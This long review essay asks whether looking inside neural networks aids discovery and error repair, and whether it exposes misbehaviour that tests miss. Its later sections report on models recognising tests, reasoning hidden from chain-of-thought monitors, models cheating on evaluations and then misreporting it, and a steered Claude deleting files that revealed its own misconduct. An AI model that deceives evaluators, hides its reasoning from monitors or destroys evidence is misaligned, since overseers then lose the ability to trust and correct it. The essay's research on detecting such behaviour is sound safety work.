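All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for that average, but the spread of results across the concepts implies that it is at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than they suggest, though luck alone probably doesn't explain it.

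In one puzzle the grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. Strong players know each element of this plan, but the combination is unusual, and a grandmaster called another plan based on the same concept "not natural". That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

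Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They accept that the new puzzles may have been easier, or that the lesson may only have primed the players to look for strange moves. A control group could have tested the second possibility. Some of the pupil networks served as controls by studying random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters had no control group. This matters for judging the value of looking inside the network, because the grandmasters saw only AlphaZero's moves during the lesson. The researchers had used the network's activations to choose and group the puzzles. If the grandmasters would have learned as much from an equal number of AlphaZero's more surprising moves, chosen without using its activations, the search for concepts was unnecessary.

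The researchers also struggled to put the concepts into words, and described one only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board. So the players may have learned something nobody can yet state.

It is at least easy to check whether the chess ideas are good, because anyone can play out the queen sacrifice or analyze it with a different engine. Claims about disease are much harder to check.

### A signal in the blood

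In January 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a study of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The model, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA from cells and blood. Each token is either one letter of the sequence or a mark for a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps to regulate genes. Prima Mente then trained a second network to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using Pleiades' internal representations of their DNA. The data for this step came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

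Earlier research had linked the disease to changes in methylation, so Goodfire expected the model to depend mainly on that. Probes could read both a fragment's methylation and its length from the last layer of Pleiades. To find out which of these the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and estimated how strongly each feature influenced the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

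Goodfire then tried to diagnose the disease from fragment lengths alone, without Pleiades. It computed seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful when it resampled the data. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) used these 11 numbers to classify 25 people from a separate study. Goodfire built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. Each classifier's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

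| Information used | AUROC in the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page presents this as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. The study itself describes only an early proof of concept. With 25 people, the intervals are so wide that fragment length may not be a better signal than methylation.

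The analysis gave Prima Mente a reason to investigate fragment lengths before many other signals. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths, so someone might have tried them on Alzheimer's disease without looking inside a model, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically studied them in that disease. Goodfire's *Customer Story* explains that Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could test any in the laboratory or seek approval from the American drug regulator.

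A usable test is still a long way off. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way, and those groups will need to be more diverse than one Oxford cohort. A new test would also have to compete with existing ones. Alzforum's *Are Alzheimer's Blood Tests Ready for Primary Care?*, a report from a 2024 conference, describes data in which a blood test for p-tau217, a form of the protein tau, detected amyloid far better than clinical assessment did. Amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

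### From the model to the world

Even if Goodfire is right that the classifier relies on fragment length, that would not show that Alzheimer's disease changes the length of DNA fragments in the blood. In the samples the classifier learned from, lengths could differ between the two groups for some reason unrelated to the disease. Goodfire acknowledges this and calls it the "interpretability-to-biology gap".

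An earlier attempt to diagnose disease from DNA went badly wrong at this step. In 2020 researchers reported that 32 of 33 types of cancer had a distinctive signature of bacteria and viruses, and most of their machine-learning classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*. The original team had matched DNA from tumours against a database in which many bacterial genomes mistakenly contained stretches of human DNA, so they had counted human DNA as bacterial. Using a cleaner database, Gihawi and colleagues found one piece of *Streptococcus* DNA in a bladder tumour where the original team had found 327,985.

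The original team introduced another error when they adjusted the counts to remove differences between batches of samples. For one rare cancer of the adrenal gland, the classifier gave the most weight to a virus called *Hepandensovirus*, although none of the 79 tumours contained any trace of it. The adjustment had turned the zeros into the same number, 3.078874655, in 71 of them. Only 77 of the thousands of other samples had a value that low, so the classifier could use the number to identify the cancer.

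Anyone who looked inside that classifier would have concluded, correctly, that it relied on the virus. Ablation would have confirmed this, since the classifier did need the number. But no experiment on the classifier could have shown that the virus was absent from the tumours. The list of microbes did help in another way, because Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious when they saw that some of the classifiers depended on species known only from the sea or from extreme environments. The original researchers have defended their broader conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, citing confirmation by independent laboratories, but this does not change the fact that the virus was absent.

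Blood handling is the most obvious factor that could distort fragment length. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* compared 219 clinical samples and found shorter fragments in plasma processed immediately than in archived plasma, probably because blood cells that burst in the meantime add their own DNA. *Decoding Glioblastoma Through Liquid Biopsy*, a 2026 review, warns that repeated freezing and thawing degrades fragments shorter than 150 base pairs. Goodfire's classifier relied heavily on fragments shorter than 147 base pairs, the length of DNA that wraps around one of the protein spools that package it in the cell. If a clinic stored blood from patients and healthy volunteers differently, a classifier could learn that difference.

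Some of Goodfire's results count against this explanation. It ranked the regions of the genome within each person, which should cancel any change that affects a whole sample equally, and the signal carried over to a second group of people. Goodfire also found that the classifier could not detect Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), and takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. This is weaker evidence, because a classifier that relied on a quirk in how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would also fail to detect Parkinson's.

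A new study would give better evidence if staff drew and processed everyone's blood in the same way, without knowing who was ill, and researchers finalized the classifier before seeing the results. Researchers could also split individual samples, process the parts differently and measure how much handling alone changes the score. If fragment length still distinguished ill people from healthy ones after these checks, it would be a genuine marker of the disease. Explaining why the lengths change would take further laboratory work.

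### Genes that are active together

Even a pattern that is real may not mean what it seems to. Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells, is a good example because biologists can compare it with experiments. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on all 18 layers of Geneformer and found 82,525 features. About 52% of them matched entries in databases of known biology, such as the genes involved in cell division. Kendiukhov removed 50 of the matched features one at a time. In the median case, this changed the model's predictions for the associated genes 2.36 times as much as its predictions for other genes.

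These matches suggest that the method works, but they are not discoveries. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* likewise checked features of a genome model against established biological concepts. Anything new would have to be among the unmatched features, which can't be checked against a database. Nearly all of Geneformer's unmatched features belong to groups that also contain matched ones, but this is almost inevitable when so few groups cover so many features. Kendiukhov accepts that sharing a group with matched features doesn't make the unmatched ones biologically meaningful.

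Kendiukhov then tested whether the features reflect which genes control which, using data from experiments that turned down one gene at a time. Of the 100 genes chosen, 48 make transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, and biologists know some of their targets. Geneformer's features responded to 92 of the 100 changes, but the responding features matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors. A sparse autoencoder trained on a wider range of tissues produced matches for five, none of them among the original three, so even these few successes may be due to chance.

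The likely explanation is that genes can be active together without one controlling the other, for instance because both respond to a third. A model can predict gene activity well from such associations alone. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer contains a lot of organised knowledge about which genes work together and very little about which genes regulate others. The test may be too harsh, since the database of targets is incomplete and the average change affected only two or three features. Even so, the experiments gave hardly any support for reading the features as a map of causes. Finding out what causes a cell's behaviour requires intervening on the cell, because ablating a feature only shows what causes the model's predictions.

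### Discoveries that a model writes down

AI systems can also make discoveries that they state outright. In 2026, for example, they wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People can be sure such a proof is correct without tracing the model's features, because correctness depends only on whether each step follows from the ones before. They still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it does, but that statement is usually a small part of the text.

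Looking inside a model is most valuable when the model has no way to state what it has found. AlphaZero produces only moves, and the Alzheimer's classifier produces only a diagnosis. A language model can explain itself in words, though the explanation may be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 but had actually added the numbers another way. A wrong explanation matters less for a mathematical proof, because a program such as Lean can check the proof itself. No such program can check a claim about Alzheimer's disease. If a language model had suggested in plain English that fragment length was a sign of the disease, the idea would have been just as likely to be true, and researchers would have needed the same blood samples to test it.

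Computer checking also works only for mathematics. A computer can check a proof about the equations of a physical theory, but only measurement can show how well the theory describes nature.

A finished proof also leaves out how the model found it. The search may have depended on ideas that would help with other problems, just as one of AlphaZero's concepts applies to many positions. Mathematicians can learn some of these ideas by reading the proof. If any others guided the search but don't appear in the proof, researchers would have to extract them from the model and test whether mathematicians could use them.

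## Does looking inside help to find and mend a model's errors?

Most people who want to look inside a model want to know whether they can rely on it when conditions change, rather than to make a discovery. They start from the premise that models that do equally well on a test may use different methods, as the two exclusive-or networks illustrated, and that different methods fail in different situations.

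Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects a lung disease in X-rays. The staff usually X-ray the sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a small tag in the corner of the picture. The presence or absence of the tag matches the diagnosis 95 times in 100. One model has learned to read the tag and nothing else. Another reads the lungs and is right 90 times in 100. Both then move to a second hospital, which uses the portable machine as often for healthy people as for ill ones, so the tag carries no information. If half the patients at each hospital are ill, and the lung model's mistakes have nothing to do with the tag, the results are:

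| Patients | Tag model correct | Lung model correct |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, all 1,000 | 950 | 900 |
| First hospital, the 50 with a misleading tag | 0 | 45 |
| Second hospital, all 1,000 | 500 | 900 |

Anyone choosing by the score at the first hospital would pick the tag model, even though it does no better than a coin toss at the second. The tag is a shortcut, and researchers also call reliance on such cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he could not answer when he could not see a face. The hospital tag is invented, but *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the cues that have influenced real medical models.

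A test at the second hospital would expose the tag model's failure even if nobody suspected the tag. But it requires data from the kind of place where people will use the model, and it reveals only that something is wrong. The first hospital could have caught the problem with its own data, because the model fails on all 50 patients whose tag is misleading, but only if someone had thought to sort the patients by tag. Looking inside the model helps mainly by suggesting what to check.

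### Asthma, horses and noodles

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, one of Lipton's examples, came from a mid-1990s project to decide which patients needed a hospital bed. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers discovered the asthma pattern through another system they tried, which learned readable rules. They assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients.

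The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried about errors they had not seen. If pregnant women had also received unusually prompt care, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending those women home.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the data, which covered 14,199 patients, with a model that calculates a risk score by adding up values from graphs, one for each of 46 attributes, such as age, and one for each of 10 pairs of attributes. The model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. A doctor could see the asthma pattern in its graph and delete or redraw that graph. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk score for patients with those conditions, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive treatment was again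 the cause.

An ordinary test would not have caught this error. The asthma rule holds wherever hospitals give asthma patients extra care, so data from a second hospital would probably have confirmed it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that a model scores higher on tests by learning such patterns. He adds that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which only needs to predict what happens under the usual care, but not a doctor deciding on treatment.

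Even so, the researchers could have found the rule without reading a neural network's weights, by giving the network the same patient record twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. A doctor could check 46 attributes this way fairly quickly, though checking all 1,035 pairs would take much longer.

A better test would have been enough to find the horse classifier's error. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate. The researchers used a method that works backwards from a model's output score, dividing it among the pixels of the picture. In the neural network, most of the score for "horse" went to the horse and its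 rider. In the older model, it went to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting off the tag weakened the older model's decision considerably and hardly affected the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The horse shortcut was found in a model that was not a neural network, but the neural network had its own shortcut. It accepts only square pictures, so the software filled in the edges of the others, and the filling around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat these blue edges as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected the heatmaps (pictures of how the score was divided) for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only when they used a program to sort the heatmaps into groups.

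The standard test did not reveal the older model's reliance on the tag because the test and training photographs came from the same collection. Testing the model on horse pictures from elsewhere would have shown that it failed, without heatmaps, but the researchers would still have had to work out the cause.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped the activations of InceptionV1, a network that sorts pictures into categories. They passed a million photographs through the network and recorded its activations at one random spot in each. A program placed similar activations close together on a flat map and divided the map into squares. For each square, the researchers averaged the activations, generated a picture that would produce roughly that average, and estimated which categories the average supported. When they compared the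 squares for "frying pan" and "wok", noodles appeared on the wok side. OpenAI, which made the atlas with researchers at Google, reported that adding noodles to the corner of an image fools the network 45% of the time.

A test with enough pictures of noodles in frying pans would have revealed this. Testers would be less likely to think of putting a baseball next to a grey whale. Doing so changes the network's answer to "great white shark", apparently because the network uses one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Carter and colleagues tried ten such additions on 1,000 pictures each, and on average the network switched to the intended category about two times in five. They also point out that patches optimised by computer to fool a network work far more reliably. Optimised patches are therefore better for simply finding weaknesses, though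 they may give little idea of what the network has confused.

These cases are famous because people looked inside a model and found something. There is no comparable record of the times when people found nothing or missed a shortcut, as the researchers at first missed the aeroplane padding.

### Signs that an answer is invented

A fault much more familiar to users is that language models produce made-up facts as fluently as true ones. If something inside the model differs when it produces a made-up fact, people could use that difference to catch the error.

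Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of fairly small models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they searched for sparse autoencoder features that were active almost only on known names, or almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. The best "known" feature responds to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The best "unknown" feature responds to a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, to a film called *20 Angry Men*, and even to Michael Jordan when his name is misspelled "Michael Joordan".

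The model also uses these signals. When Ferrando and colleagues steered the smaller Gemma chat model along the "unknown" direction, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they altered its weights so that no part of the model could write to that direction, it declined far less often. Steering along the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, though on average this reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also found that the "unknown" direction works partly by weakening the attention heads that normally fetch facts about a name.

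Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude, which declines to answer by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, features that respond to a familiar name may inhibit the default even when the model has not learned the fact in question. Questions about famous people are therefore a particular risk. A model may recognise a singer's name, fail to decline, and make up the singer's shoe size.

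This explains one kind of invented answer well, but it does not immediately provide a fix. Steering along the "unknown" direction also made Gemma refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Doing this for every question would replace invented answers with needless refusals, so a useful fix has to pick out the claims that are wrong.

### Training on an internal signal

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, attempted such a repair on Gemma 3 12B at Goodfire. They started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by searching the web. The team then trained two probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's work. One finds the claims, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is invented.

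When that probability is high, the model receives the claim again in a separate context and must maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, score the retractions and corrections. These scores are the main part of the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The original Gemma also rates whether each response is legible and on topic. The reward is the product of all the scores, so an unreadable or off-topic response gets a low reward.

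After 360 steps of training, the complete system produced 58% fewer invented claims than the original model. In this version the probes kept running while the model wrote, and they chose the best of 32 candidate corrections for each claim they flagged. The total has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model, which invents less even when no probes are running;
- 13 points came from retractions and corrections that resolved an invented claim;
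- 35 points came from placing the corrections in the answer while the model was still writing it, after which it invented less in the remainder.

The largest part of the benefit, about half, came from monitoring the model and interrupting it, and hardly depends on the training. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and with corrections placed in the same way.

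Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's own ratings. They prompted Gemma to rate its corrections from 1 to 10 and picked the one with the highest rating. With 256 candidates, selection by the probes led to a proper correction or retraction almost 15 percentage points more often than selection by Gemma's ratings. This suggests that Gemma's activations contain information about its errors that its ratings do not reflect. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts and Gemma had only a prompt. A small text classifier trained on the same verdicts would be a stronger baseline. Gemini itself could have supplied the reward, but at about 90 times the cost.

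A model can reduce its errors by saying less, so Prasad and colleagues checked for this. The trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. When corrections were placed in the answer, the number fell to 59.1, so a small part of the reduction in errors may come from saying less. Scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, although MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. A more serious concern is that Gemini both provided the verdicts for the probes and graded the final answers. If Gemini makes systematic mistakes, the training would pass them on and the evaluation would not detect them. The researchers audited some of the grading by hand for this reason.

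The probes detected 56% of the claims that the trained model invented, and the model dealt properly with 58% of those, so about two thirds of the invented claims went uncorrected. About 15% of the claims that the probes flagged were true.

Training a model on an internal signal can make that signal useless. A probe computes its score from activations, so training can raise the score either by making the model do what the probe is supposed to detect or by shifting its activations in the direction the probe reads while its behavior stays the same. Training rewards both equally. The second change removes what may have been the only warning people had. This matters even more for signals of deception, or of a model's awareness that it is being tested.

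Prasad and colleagues reduced the danger by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which read whatever the model in training had written. The model therefore couldn't raise its reward just by shifting its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that misleads the frozen copy, such as false corrections that sound convincing. This does not seem to have happened on a large scale, since Gemini, which checks claims on the web, also found more successful corrections as training went on. The probes worked just as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change this.

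They also say the mechanisms behind the improvement remain elusive. They found a signal that accompanies invented claims and used it without needing to know how Gemma invents them.

### Locating a fact and changing it

An older hope was to correct an error by finding the part of the network responsible for it and changing only that part. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

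The researchers located the facts with a method called causal tracing. In one example, the model is given "The Space Needle is in the city of" and assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" cuts the probability to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If restoring some layers raises the probability of "Seattle" again, those layers must carry information about the fact.

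To change the facts, they used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one layer so that the model gives a different answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Rome. Causal tracing had guided the choice of which layers to edit, and ROME worked well. If tracing does show where to edit, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact.

Hase and colleagues checked this for 652 facts. In layer 6, which ROME normally edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). Most other layers showed almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

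ROME rarely failed, so these figures need to be read with care. Its average score was above 96% in every layer the researchers tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But if an edit works in almost any layer, there is little point in finding the right one first. The researchers also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In the task they had designed to resemble tracing most closely, the tracing results did help to predict success. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

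A plausible reason is that information about a fact passes through many layers on its way to the output, and an edit in any of them can override it. Causal tracing was still useful because it led researchers to an editing method that works, though apparently not for the reason they had in mind.

Caruana's pneumonia model is easier to repair because it simply adds up the contributions of separate graphs. Deleting the asthma graph removes only that graph's contribution. But part of the pattern may survive in the graph for chronic lung disease, so whoever edits the model has to know which other attributes tend to occur with asthma.

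### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar inputs

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could make a detector of harmful requests more reliable. The detector used the activations of Gemma 2 9B and had to work even on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. The 4,046 training examples included several tricks that people use to disguise harmful requests. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples included new tricks, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

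The ordinary linear probe, which can draw on every activation, was almost perfect on the unfamiliar examples, with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe limited to about 20 sparse autoencoder features matched it on familiar data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar data, and a probe with a single feature could not even fit the training examples. Further training of the sparse autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the probes with few features to do well, because if each feature stands for a meaningful concept, a probe that can use only a few of them should have less chance to learn shortcuts.

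Smith and colleagues are unsure why. A linear probe trained on the sparse autoencoder's rewritten activations also did worse on unfamiliar examples, which shows that the autoencoder loses some relevant information. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. It's also possible that shortcuts have features of their own, in which case limiting the number of features would not exclude them.

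The result counts against breaking activations down into features that people can interpret, at least for this purpose, but not against looking inside, since a linear probe reads activations too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published the same year, came to a similar conclusion. Probes built on sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared when the researchers tried hard enough to find a good simple method for comparison. Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

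Later evidence has been mixed at best. In October 2025, Goodfire described probes built on sparse autoencoders that detect personal information for the company Rakuten, so the technique has at least one commercial use. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on an artificial problem whose true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

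Smith and colleagues' one clear success with sparse autoencoders was finding a shortcut in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the examples and found that all the questions were in the harmless set, so a detector could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a request was harmless. They removed such differences in format before training the final probes, which probably contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. They doubt they would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can also find such shortcuts. Smith and colleagues mention one, which is to run a linear probe over a large collection of ordinary text and read the passages that score highest.

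## Can a model's insides show misbehaviour that tests miss?

The horse classifier that relied on a source tag could not distinguish a test from ordinary use, so testing it on pictures from another collection would have revealed the problem. Better tests help less with a model that can make this distinction, because it may behave well in every test, including the improved ones, and differently afterwards. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The term means only that the model's text or activations differ between tests and real use, not that the model is conscious.

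### Models that recognise a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in autumn 2025, rarely deceived anyone in tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, one of the outside testers, could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests. Models have since come to recognise tests more easily, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, models recognise tests from made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke bad behaviour.

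Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, even when they often recognise the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of people using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

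The explanation seems to be that the models often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the test material. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model that it was in a test, its results did not change significantly, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose shifted them substantially in opposite directions. They matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, evaluators can't correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for evaluation awareness, because the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for, and the model does not always write that down.

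### Reasoning that stays off the page

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety, since a monitor can read the reasoning for signs of bad intent. They warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

In March 2026, monitoring a model's written reasoning still looked fairly reliable. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities told 13 models to alter their written reasoning, for example by avoiding a certain word, and the models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, was less confident. *Evidence & Trends in AI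 Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a model are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

Part of the reason is that models can do more without writing anything. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives AISI's figures for mathematics problems solved with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,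 according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning can be a poor guide. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, so an omission does not make the whole explanation false. More worryingly, in an AISI simulation, one OpenAI model checked another's records and missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Nobody has explained why, but a plausible justification may persuade a monitor much as it would a person.

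Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards does not help much either. AISI tested five leading models in 475 runs each, and all five cheated in some of them. When asked, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

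### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports the company's tests of the model, contains the best-known attempt to get round evaluation awareness by looking inside a model. One test consists of 100 invented situations in which the model, acting as a company's assistant, could do something wrong, such as destroying evidence against itself. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved about 11% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

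To find out how much the good behaviour depended on this suspicion, the researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent it. Four came from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt states that the assistant is undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second that it is having a conversation with a user. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted one set from the other. This largely cancels out what the prompts have in common, such as being in English and mentioning an AI, and leaves a direction for "this is a test".

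The other ten directions were sparse autoencoder features. Four had become more active on such tests during training, including features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model wrote about being tested.

They then subtracted one direction at a time from the activations, at every position in the text, while the model worked through the 100 situations. Subtracting too little has no effect and subtracting too much produces gibberish, so they adjusted the strength by trial and error and discarded garbled transcripts. Every direction made the model write about tests less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, at rates of up to 8–9%, though for most directions the rate was between 1% and 5% or zero.

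In one situation, the unaltered model refused to delete files that would have revealed its misconduct. When researchers subtracted the "testing" direction, the model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unaltered model had not mentioned a test, which suggests that an unwritten suspicion of being tested contributed to its refusal.

The researchers repeated the experiment on two other sets of situations, with quite different results:

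| Situations | Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, direction subtracted | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Anthropic concluded from this case that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, which is a stronger claim than the results support. Even with its suspicion reduced, Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than Sonnet 4, and far better on research sabotage. Subtracting the directions had a larger effect on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in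 training, and sometimes made it behave worse than Sonnet 4. The later training had therefore improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

The 8% figure is also less precise than it sounds, because it is the highest of 14 attempts with 100 situations each. If every direction had a true rate of 4% and the attempts were independent, the highest would typically be about 8% by luck.

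### Why two sentences did as well as a sparse autoencoder

Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that the most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them. They generally think sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better by writing examples of it.

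That makes sense here because the researchers knew they were interested in tests and could specify the idea in two sentences. A sparse autoencoder learns its list of features without such guidance, so it may have spread suspicion of a test over several features, such as fiction, fakery and living in a simulation, each of which also covers other things. The features did give a hint that the prompts could not, though, because their growing activity during training suggested that the model was learning to recognise this kind of test.

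### A hidden tendency or a side effect?

Steering is a crude intervention, and the misaligned actions might have resulted from damage it did to the model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work.

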